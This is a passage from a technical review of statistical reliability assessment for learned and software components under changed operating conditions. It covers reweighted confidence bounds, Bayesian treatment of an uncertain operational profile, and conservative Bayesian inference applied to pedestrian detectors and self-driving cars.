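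A small distance does not guarantee a small ratio. In the five-class example, the distance is 0.1 and the ratio is 51, so a rate of 0.001 could rise to 0.101 under the distance bound and 0.051 under the ratio bound. The suite of 1,600 synthetic driving scenarios that oversampled difficult conditions had a similar distance from the intended profile, about 0.106, but a much smaller ratio. The distance bound would allow a rate of 0.001 to rise to about 0.107. The most undersampled class is only about 1.6 times as common in the profile as in the suite, so the ratio bound limits the rate to about 0.0016 if the shares within each class match.

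Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, study the case where an assessor knows enough to set a limit, such as a cap on the weights or on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They look for the worst distribution within that limit and show that it always puts the highest weights on the inputs with the highest risk. To exclude the least plausible cases, they also require that the true weight never decreases as the estimated weight increases.

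The vans show how much each piece of knowledge is worth. The detector failed on 0.38% of the test images and fails on 1.1% of those in use. Leaving sampling error aside, the limits are:

| What the assessor knows about the shift | Highest possible failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance is 0.4 | 40.4% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.51 | 17.4% |
| No image is more than 5 times as frequent in use | 1.9% |
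| As above, and the weight depends only on day or night and is higher at night | 1.1% |

Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern with real data. They made 90% prediction intervals for the quality of red wines using data on white wines. Uncorrected and reweighted intervals both covered fewer than 90% of the red wines. Intervals based on the divergence alone were extremely wide, while those that also used the ordering covered about 90% without becoming much wider.

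The caps are hard to establish. Counts of operating conditions can support a cap for classes, but a cap for every image is an assumption. Worst-case estimates from data can also be too low. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), models that predict where the losses occur may smooth over rare regions with high losses unless the dataset is very large.

### Tests with failures

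Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires a clean record, which learned components almost never have. The scale factor still works, because

$$\lambda_{\text{use}} = \sum_i p_i q_i \le S\sum_i \hat{p}_i q_i$$

and the last sum is the average failure probability over the tests as run. The assessor can bound this average and multiply by $S$. The standard tool for the average is the Clopper–Pearson bound, but it assumes that every test has the same chance of failing. The vans' detector had 9,000 tests with a failure probability of about 0.2% and 1,000 with about 2%.

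Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, showed that despite such differences, the standard 95% upper bound remains valid for the average failure probability unless all but one of the tests fail. No system considered for safety-related use would fail that often. For 38 failures in 10,000 tests, Clopper–Pearson gives an upper bound of 0.50%. Multiplying this by the scale factor of 5 gives 2.5%, compared with a reweighted estimate of 1.1%.

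That figure is high because it doesn't account for where the failures occurred. A tighter method bounds each class separately and weights the results by $p_i$. To keep 95% confidence overall, the assessor divides the 5% risk of error between the two classes. The bounds are then 0.32% by day and 3.1% at night, which give a weighted total of 1.7%. With many classes, each gets only a tiny part of the 5%, and the total bound becomes looser than necessary.

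*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) handles the weighted sum directly. It adapts an interval by Fay and Feuer for rates that are weighted sums of Poisson counts, a good approximation for rare failures. Let $k_i$ be the number of failures in class $i$, $c_i = p_i/n_i$ the weight of each one, and $c$ the largest weight. The upper bound is

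$$\frac{v}{2y}\,\chi^2_{1-\alpha}\!\left(\frac{2y^2}{v}\right), \qquad y = c + \sum_i c_i k_i, \qquad v = c^2 + \sum_i c_i^2 k_i$$

where $\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(d)$ is the quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In effect, it adds one more failure in the class where a failure counts most. For the vans it gives 1.6%. With no failures at all, it reduces to $c\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. Unlike their bound, it rests on an approximation once there are failures, so it suits a claim with some margin.

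The exact method is to use a Buehler limit, which *Letter to the Editor* (2012) defines as the smallest upper limit that has the required confidence and never decreases as a chosen statistic increases. If the statistic is the reweighted failure rate, the limit for a test record with no failures in the five-class example is the exact value, 0.040. For other records, finding the limit requires a computer search over all possible combinations of class failure probabilities.

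Election auditors use another method to combine evidence from separate groups of ballots, and it also works when the samples contain errors. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) uses Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values of independent tests. This is flexible but somewhat less precise. For two classes with no observed failures, it would raise the budget from 3.0 to 4.7 and the bound by 58%.

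A developer who already knows about some failures may care more about new kinds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input causes a new kind of failure, and uses the bound to decide when testing can stop. The method also works when test inputs come from a different distribution than deployment inputs, if the difference is known.

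### When the profile is uncertain

So far, the assessor has known the shares $p_i$ or a range for them. A two-stage Bayesian method treats them as uncertain. Counts from operation give a posterior for the profile, and test results give a posterior for the failure probability in each class. The assessor draws a profile and a failure probability $q_i$ for each class from these posteriors, computes $\sum p_i q_i$, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about both the profile and the failure probabilities.

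For the vans, uniform priors and the 10,000 tests give a mean failure rate of 1.15%. If the share of night images is known to be exactly half, the standard deviation is 0.23 percentage points. If the share is estimated from 200 independent images, half of them night scenes, the standard deviation rises to 0.24 points, and with 20 images it rises to 0.30. A few hundred logged images are therefore enough here, and any further effort should go into night tests.

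*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this type for language models. The failure probabilities of related classes, such as two kinds of coding task, share a prior, so the estimate for a class with few tests also draws on results from the others. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters and gets a range of posteriors. The class weights can be fixed or have distributions, although the main theorems take them as fixed. In the paper's data, GPT-4o answered 91% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55% of another, so its accuracy on reading tasks could be anywhere between these figures, depending on the mix of the two sets.

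Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, add a way to avoid stating a prior mean for the profile. The assessor fixes only the total weight $s$ of the prior. After $M$ logged demands, $m_k$ of them in class $k$, the expected share of that class lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{s+M} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{s+M}$$

With $s = 2$ and 100 logged demands, a class that never appeared has an expected share between 0 and 2%. For class 3 in the five-class example, 2% would be ten times its share of the tests.

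They applied the approach to three language models that read a chemical's hazard statements from a regulator's web page and vote on the answer. With no usage log, they assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement. The posterior mean failure probability of the voting system varied by 2.6 percentage points depending on the prior. Letting the 20% vary between 5% and 35% widened the range to 3.8 points, so most of the uncertainty came from the tests.

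Even the narrower range is probably too optimistic. The tests covered nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model, and the calculation treated every run as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the upper end of the range for the best single model rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. These ranges also cover only the posterior mean and leave out the sampling error around it.

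A more basic problem is that averaging over profiles can hide a site where the system fails more often. In the five-class system with uniform priors for the failure probabilities, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.037 at a site where class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands. If the assessor thinks it equally likely that class 3 makes up 0.2%, the combined 95% bound falls to about 0.030. That bound holds for a site picked at random but is too low for sites with the higher share. A supplier who sells to both kinds of site needs a separate claim for each, or the worst-case bound.

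The profile may also change while the counts accumulate. Haensel and colleagues pool all observations from the deployed cars, old and new. If 100,000 records from the first city include 10% night driving and 1,000 from a new city include 50%, the pooled share is 10.4%. The estimate looks precise because it rests on 101,000 records, but it is far off for the cars in the new city. The first stage should use only records from the place and period that the claim covers. (The second stage has its own weak point, the prior for the failure probabilities, which the assessor may prefer to specify only in part.)

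### Whether the tests within a class resemble use

Like reweighting, all the class-based bounds assume that $q_i$ is the same in testing and in use. This assumption cannot be checked from $n_i$ and $p_i$.

Suppose class 5 in the example contains a sub-condition that makes up 1% of the class in use but is missing from the class's 1,500 tests. If the system always fails under that sub-condition, it would still pass every test, but its failure probability when the profiles match would be at least 0.005, five times the 95% bound. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound without changing the failure probability.

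In the chemical data, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs (10%) with substances that have several hazard statements. All seven failures came from one of the seven substances in this class, on which the model failed in 7 of 10 runs. If half of the users' requests in the class concerned that substance, the failure rate would be 35%, and if none did, it would be zero. The nine substances in the data were chosen for convenience, so the 10% describes little beyond the test set. Real requests are also hard to sort into these classes, because the number of hazard statements is the answer the system is supposed to find. An operator would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule, which would change the mix of substances in each class.

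Classes based on software structure have a different problem. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each program segment runs under the new profile. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also has a version that uses executions per run in place of $p_i$. This approach assumes that a segment fails equally often per execution regardless of its input data. An ordinary neural network performs the same operations on every image, so all the ratios would stay at 1 and the bound would not change even if the cameras switched from daytime to night-time use.

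Engineers can partly check the assumption by splitting a class on anything they recorded, such as street lighting or camera model, and comparing the parts' failure rates. If the rates differ, engineers should make the parts separate classes. They can also train a classifier to tell the test images in a class from the operational ones, although it may pick up differences that do not affect failures. Neither check works for a class with only six tests.

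If a sub-condition is known but untested, it can add no more to the failure rate than its share of use. *agent-risk* (2026) gives such an interval for AI agents. The lower end is the probability of failure under tested conditions, and the upper end adds the share of deployment that testing never covered. In the van example, if a third of the night images come from unlit roads that the tests missed, the tested conditions contribute 0.77 percentage points and the unlit roads make up 16.7% of use, so the failure rate lies between 0.77% and 17.4%. The interval holds only if the agent's behaviour depends only on the recorded conditions and chance. Otherwise, an unlogged input can make the same recorded condition safe in testing and unsafe in deployment.

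The assessor can allow for unrecorded differences by stating a limit $c$ on their size and raising the bound to match. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common within its class in use as it was in the tests, the failure probability is at most $c$ times the bound. With $c = 3$, the bound for the five-class system rises from 0.001 to 0.003, and returning it to 0.001 takes three times as many tests. Randomly sampling test inputs from operation within each class reduces $c$ to 1, but this requires collecting and labelling real images from every class, including the rare ones.

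## Conservative Bayesian inference

The confidence bounds so far use only the test results and the profile. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the developers built the component and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure probabilities. Few assessors have evidence for more than one or two of those ranges. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the method gives the worst result over all priors that agree with that part.

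### How an ordinary prior can be too optimistic

Suppose an assessor has good reasons to be 90% sure that a component fails on at most 1 input in 10,000, but knows nothing about the other 10%. To complete the prior, the assessor spreads the 10% evenly over all higher failure probabilities, which looks neutral. The component then handles 1,000 inputs without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it fails on more than 1 input in 1,000 is now only 0.0045%.

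Most of that reassurance comes from the even spread. It puts nine tenths of the doubt on failure probabilities above 0.1, and a component that bad would almost certainly fail within the first hundred inputs. The clean record therefore removes nearly all the doubt, although the assessor never had evidence that a bad component would be so easy to catch. If the assessor instead puts the whole 10% doubt on a failure probability just above 1 in 1,000, the same record leaves a doubt of 4.3%, almost a thousand times as much.

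Standard families of priors have the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compare three Beta distributions, which analysts often choose because they simplify the arithmetic. All three have an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000, yet before any test, the probability that the component is at least that good is 60% under one, 63% under another and 83% under the third. Such differences would matter less with plentiful data, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the conclusion remains sensitive to them when there are few or no failures.

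### Deriving the worst prior

In the simplest form of CBI, the assessor states only a prior probability $\theta$ that the component's failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. The component then passes $n$ independent tests drawn from the operational profile, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that its failure probability is at most $b$, where $b > \varepsilon$.

A component with failure probability $x$ passes all the tests with probability $(1-x)^n$. Let $A$ be the average of this quantity over the part of the prior at or below $b$, and $B$ the average over the part above $b$, each weighted by the prior's probabilities. The posterior confidence in $b$ is $A/(A+B)$, so the worst prior makes $A$ as small and $B$ as large as the assessor's statement allows:

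1. The probability $\theta$ has to lie somewhere between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Since $(1-x)^n$ falls as $x$ rises, it adds least to $A$ when all of it sits at $\varepsilon$.
2. The remaining $1-\theta$ can lie anywhere above $\varepsilon$. Any of it between $\varepsilon$ and $b$ would add to $A$, so the worst prior puts all of it above $b$.
3. Above $b$, it adds most to $B$ when it sits as close to $b$ as possible, because such a component is the likeliest to pass the tests despite missing the target.

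The lowest possible confidence is therefore

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $b = 0.001$, this gives:

| Failure-free inputs | Confidence, $\theta = 0.9$ | Confidence, $\theta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.711 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.937 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The two-point prior says that the failure probability is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above $b$. Nobody has to believe this. It is the least favourable prior that the assessor's evidence cannot exclude, so any fuller prior that agrees with the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence.

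The roles of the three numbers are easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{confidence}}{1-\text{confidence}} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right)^n \approx \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(b-\varepsilon)n}$$

The prior sets the starting odds, and each clean test multiplies them by about 1.0009. Reaching 95% takes 830 tests with $\theta = 0.9$ and 3,270 with $\theta = 0.5$. The standard confidence bound, which uses no prior, takes about 3,000 tests, although its 95% has a different meaning. CBI needs fewer tests than the standard bound only if $\theta$ is above about 0.56.

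The exact value of $\varepsilon$ matters much less, as long as it is well below $b$. Tripling $\varepsilon$ to 0.0003 raises the number of tests needed from 830 to 1,067. But no number of tests can support a bound below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has not ruled out a component whose failure probability is exactly $\varepsilon$.

### From expert claims to road accidents

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced CBI in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They took an expert's claim about a failure probability, along with the expert's doubt about that claim, and looked for the worst average failure probability after a period of safe operation. If the expert is 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the worst average is about 0.1 before any operation, since the remaining 10% allows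 for a system that always fails. It drops to 0.0005 after 100 failure-free demands and to 0.00014 after 1,000. Strigini (2023) explains in workshop slides that this happens because safe operation shows that even a system from the "unlucky 10%" cannot be very bad.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, dealt with software that may contain no faults at all. For a simple protection system, an assessor can reasonably give a probability $\theta$ to a failure probability of exactly zero. After $n$ failure-free demands, the probability that the next $m$ will also be failure-free is at least

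$$\min_x \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^n}$$

If $m$ equals $n$, the guaranteed probability is 97.4% for $\theta = 0.9$ and 82.8% for $\theta = 0.5$, whatever $n$ is. Meeting 1,000 demands correctly can thus support a claim about the next 1,000. A single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because it rules out perfection and the assessor has stated no other prior belief.

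Such a prior does not suit an image classifier, since no one expects a classifier to be right on every image. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended CBI to records with failures, with cars as the example. If $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the probability of the record is proportional to $x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$. The worst prior still has two points, one at or below $\varepsilon$ where this expression is smallest and one above $b$ where it is largest. The assessor must also state a lower limit $p_l$ on the failure probability, set for instance by tyre or engine failures that no software could prevent.

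Their target was the American human driver's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and they assumed that the maker had aimed for a rate 100 times lower. If prior confidence that the maker had achieved this is 90%, it takes 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the target is met, and if it is 10%, it takes 476 million. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used no prior and found that 275 million were needed, roughly the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

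After one death, CBI with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. The worst prior now puts 90% of its probability at the lower limit, $10^{-15}$ per mile, because a car that safe would almost never have had the accident. In the earlier example, with a lower limit of $10^{-6}$, one failure raises the requirement from 830 tests to about 7,660, and each further failure adds about 6,900. Lowering the limit to $10^{-8}$ raises the requirement after one failure to about 12,250 tests, and with a limit of zero no number of tests would be enough.

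This form of CBI is therefore useful for components that almost never fail. For the pedestrian detector, which failed 38 of 10,000 tests, the confidence bounds that weight failures by class are a better choice.

### Predicting failure-free operation

An operator may care less about the failure probability than about the probability of getting through the next $m$ inputs without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the conservative inference problem for that second probability when an assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and gives a probability to each. Their solution covers records with and without failures.

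They compared it with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. The CBI assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the failure probability is below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. Both assessors want to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will be failure-free. The table gives the total number of demands, including failures, that each needs to observe.

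| Failures observed | Uniform prior | CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

With no failures, CBI needs ten times as many demands as inference from the uniform prior. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability above $10^{-4}$, spread so widely that a few thousand failure-free demands rule out most of it. The worst prior puts the same 99.99% at a single point near 0.00024, which is low enough to remain plausible after many failure-free tests but high enough to put the next 46 demands at risk. The tenfold gap therefore measures how much the uniform prior's result depended on its shape. As the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

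Sparse statements can also make the task impossible. If the assessor gives probabilities for only two intervals of the failure probability and the component fails once, the guaranteed probability is zero however many successes follow. The worst prior places all of the lower interval's probability at a failure probability of zero, which the failure rules out, and all of the upper interval's probability at a failure probability near one. Three intervals avoid this, but for the claim about 46 demands the middle interval must end below about 0.00022.

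Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism in CBI is "relative, not absolute", because each claim has its own worst prior, which the assessor has to find separately. For the assessor who is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and has seen 100 failure-free tests, the worst prior for claiming a bound of 0.001 puts the remaining 10% at 0.001. Reusing that prior to calculate the average failure probability gives 0.00018, but the true worst case is 0.00049, from a prior that puts the 10% at about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of reuse always errs towards optimism.

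### Correlated tests

All these results assume independent tests, but successive video frames are not independent, and a fault in the test equipment can affect every run. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this assumption by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda$ equals the failure probability $x$, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. At $\lambda = 1$ the system either passes every test or fails every test, so it passes all $n$ with probability $1-x$, however large $n$ is.

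Suppose the assessor gives a small probability $\phi$ to positive correlation, no larger than $1-\theta$, and none to negative correlation. The worst prior combines it with a failure probability just above $b$ and with $\lambda = 1$, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\phi)(1-b)^n + \phi(1-b)}$$

The last term never shrinks. With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $b = 0.001$ as before, a doubt of 1% has this effect:

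| Failure-free tests | Certain of independence | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.971 |
| 30,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.818 |
| 50,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.378 |

Confidence peaks at 0.981 after about 4,400 tests and then falls. A component with a failure probability of 0.0001 should fail about five times in 50,000 tests, and it has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. A perfect record is much more likely if the test set-up is faulty and can never reveal a failure, for example because the test inputs are all easy or the program that checks the answers misses errors.

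Salako and Zhao report larger effects for stricter claims. After 100,000 failure-free tests, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the 99% bound is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ if the assessor is certain that test outcomes are independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises the bound to 0.1, over 2,000 times higher. Doubt about negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, had no visible effect when the record was failure-free.

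If the software might be perfect, more testing no longer reduces confidence, but the doubt still limits it. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\theta = 0.9$ and a 1% doubt, confidence rises towards 0.989 but no higher. A few failures can remove this limit, because perfectly correlated tests cannot produce a mixture of failures and successes. Confidence can then approach certainty, but this takes far more tests. If the failures are isolated and the prior doubt $\phi$ is at least $\theta$, confidence stays at zero.

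For a learned component, spending money on reducing $\phi$ may therefore be more useful than spending it on further tests. To reduce it, testers can take frames from separate journeys, compare their sampling with the operational profile, and insert known errors into the results to see whether the checkers catch them.

### Logs that omit the kind of error

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous move (a false negative). Logs often record that a failure occurred but not which kind, partly because telling the two apart takes work. For example, if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it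 hadn't braked.

Recording the type of each error makes no difference until there is a failure, but then it can make an enormous difference. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative. A log that records only "one failure" has a probability proportional to $(p+q)(1-p-q)^{n-1}$, while a log that records "one false negative" has a probability proportional to $q(1-p-q)^{n-1}$, which is zero if $q$ is zero. An assessor who has set a lower limit only on the total $p+q$ cannot exclude a good monitor that never makes false negatives, and under the worst prior every good monitor is of this type. One false negative then proves that the monitor is bad, and confidence drops to zero permanently.

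In the earlier example, with a lower limit of $10^{-6}$ on the total, the assessor with the vague log needs about 7,660 tests after one failure, while no number of tests is enough for the assessor with the precise log. The assessor with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both used a method that guarantees the most pessimistic answer.

An assessor can regain confidence after a failure if the probability of each kind of error has a lower limit. Salako and Muhammad set both limits at $10^{-15}$ and assumed 90% prior confidence in a total error probability of at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. If the monitor fails once after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions, an assessor who knows the kind of error needs about $10^{13}$ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who doesn't know it needs about a thousandth as many.

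They also prove that an assessor can get a conservative result from a log that doesn't record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative. With two such failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false positives, for two false negatives and for one of each, and reports the lowest. This method requires many more tests.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a similar effect in protection systems with two independent channels, either of which can shut down the plant. A model that records only whether the whole system failed can give more optimistic predictions than one that records whether each channel failed. If the channel that the assessor thought might be perfect fails but the other responds correctly, the simpler model counts a success and still treats the failed channel as possibly perfect. The CBI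 guarantee covers only priors that use the same evidence and the same model of failures, so a conservative calculation can become optimistic when it leaves out the results for each channel.

### Where $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ could come from for a neural network

CBI requires the assessor to state less, but the result still depends strongly on what they do state. An assessor who claims $\theta = 0.9$ reports 95% confidence after 830 clean tests. If the evidence supports only $\theta = 0.5$, the correct figure is 68%.

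Using $\theta$ reduces the total testing needed only if $\theta$ comes from evidence other than ordinary testing. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes about 23,000 failure-free tests to become 90% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0001, over seven times as many as it takes to support the bound of 0.001 directly. The same tests also cannot be used both to justify the prior and to update it.

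For conventional software, that evidence is mainly verification and the record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating what share of systems that passed the same proofs later turned out to have no safety faults, and then lowering the estimate to be cautious. Few such data exist, even for conventional software. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, notes that critical software should show no faults after its developers finish checking it, so nobody can judge a standard by counting the faults it prevents. Rushby proposes experiments to test the theory that links standards to confidence in fault-freeness.

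Past assessment failures are also a reason to avoid values of $\theta$ close to 1. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough and costly assessments proved badly wrong. If one in ten assessments of a given type fails in this way, an assessor who relies on that type alone should not set $\theta$ above 0.9.

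Neural networks lack the main source of prior confidence, because engineers cannot yet prove that their design is correct. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a prior from checks of how stable a network's answers are under small changes to the input, but describes linking other development activities to the error rate as an open challenge. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper lists further sources, including independent tests, comparable systems and structured interviews with experts. Its most concrete evidence supports the lower limit on the error rate. One study it cites evaluated 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets and found persistent errors throughout. Such results justify saying that a detector is imperfect, but they give no reason to be 90% sure that it errs less than once in nine billion decisions, which is the target in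 Salako and Muhammad's example.

Zhao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by basing the prior on the safety subsystem around the network. A simple monitor that stops the car may contain no learned parts, so engineers can verify it by established methods. This works for hazards that the monitor can detect on its own, for instance with a radar that measures the distance to an obstacle. But if the monitor relies on the network to detect pedestrians, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses, and verifying the monitor's code provides little evidence about the car's failure probability.

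A developer with a long series of releases can also count how many earlier versions met the target in use. If 18 of 20 did, a $\theta$ somewhat below 0.9 is defensible for the next version, provided it was trained and tested in the same way. But judging each of the 20 versions takes tens of thousands of labelled inputs from operation, and the results apply to the operational profile of that time. Under further assumptions, a prior that links two environments can carry this confidence over to a new profile. A team building its first detector has no such record. If it cannot defend a $\theta$ above about 0.56 in the example with $b = 0.001$, the standard bound with its 3,000 failure-free tests requires less work and no prior.

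## Reusing failure-free operation after conditions change

A vehicle that drives all winter without a failure provides evidence about winter driving. In summer the operational profile changes, and the assessor has to decide how much of that record still counts. IEC 61508 accepts experience of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, argue that a record from slightly different conditions is still relevant, but less so, and that it is hard to quantify how much less. CBI offers a way to do this when the assessor has some confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

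### Why the old result is not a safe prior

Using the assessor's probabilities at the end of winter as the prior for summer can be too optimistic, even if summer is certain to be no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalent result for a new system that replaces an old one, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They expect the same mathematics to apply when one system moves to a new environment.

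Suppose that after the winter the assessor considers failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 scenarios equally likely. The vehicle then completes 1,000 summer scenarios without a failure. With the winter result as the prior, the assessor is 99.995% confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, because a vehicle that fails in 1 in 100 scenarios would almost never complete 1,000 without a failure.

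But a vehicle that failed once in 100 winter scenarios may do better in summer and still miss the target. If its summer failure probability is just above 0.001, it has a 37% chance of a clean record. The assessor's confidence should then be only 71%, even though summer is no worse than winter in either case, because the improvement makes an inadequate vehicle harder to detect.

The shortcut is safe before any summer driving and can become too optimistic only when the assessor updates it with that driving. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability has a Beta distribution with a mean of about 0.001, and the new system is certain to be no worse. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, the shortcut gives a mean failure probability of 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million.

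The belief that conditions are no worse can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial platform. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number became too large for the software to convert, and the first flight failed in 1996.

### A joint prior for two sets of conditions

To avoid the shortcut, the assessor treats the two failure probabilities as separate unknowns, $X_A$ under the old conditions and $X_B$ under the new ones, and makes three statements about them:

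$$P(X_A \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le X_A) = \varphi$$

The first two constraints apply the usual partial prior to each set of conditions. The third is the no-worse-than constraint, in which $\varphi$ is the assessor's confidence that the change does no harm. Littlewood and colleagues used this constraint to bound the average failure probability. Salako and colleagues later extended the approach to confidence in a bound $b$ and to several other forms of improvement claim. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (2021) contains the proofs.

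When $\varphi$ is larger than $\theta$ and $\theta$ is larger than one half, the worst prior has four points:

| Old failure probability | New failure probability | Prior probability | With $\theta = 0.8$, $\varphi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varphi + \theta - 1$ | 0.7 |
| 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $1 - \varphi$ | 0.1 |
| 0 | just above $b$ | $1 - \varphi$ | 0.1 |
| just above $b$ | just above $b$ | $\varphi - \theta$ | 0.1 |

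If the assessor can defend a lower limit on the failure probability, it replaces the zero in the third row. After $n_A \ge 1$ failure-free scenarios under the old conditions and $n_B$ under the new ones, the lowest possible confidence that $X_B \le b$ is

$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B} + (\varphi-\theta)(1-b)^{n_A+n_B}}$$

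Successes under the old conditions help by reducing the weight of the fourth row. They do not reduce the weight of the third row, which describes a system that is flawless under the old conditions but inadequate under the new ones. Few assessors would consider such a system plausible, but none of the three statements rules it out.

The method can still greatly reduce the testing needed. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a carmaker is 90% confident that its car causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and wants 95% confidence that it causes at most one in 100 million. Testing in a single city would take 75.5 million fatality-free miles. With $\varphi = 0.95$ and 460 million fatality-free miles in a first city, the new city requires only about 17 million. Further driving in the first city increases the requirement again, an effect that Zhao and colleagues also found. If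 $\varphi$ is below $\theta$ but above $1-\theta$, its exact value makes no difference.

### One vehicle in winter and summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the three constraints to a vehicle that stays in one city while the season changes. They set $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $b = 0.001$, $\theta = 0.8$ and $\varphi = 0.9$. They report that, given 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence rises from 0.844 with no winter scenarios to about 0.899 with 1,000. They also report that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

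These confidences are too high to be worst cases. The paper omits the proof of its theorem and refers to earlier work for a similar one. The four-point prior above satisfies every constraint that the paper prints, and it gives lower values:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence under the four-point prior | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| 1 | 0.807 | |
| 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.899 |
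| 2,200 | 0.858 | |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | |
| 30,000 | 0.294 | |

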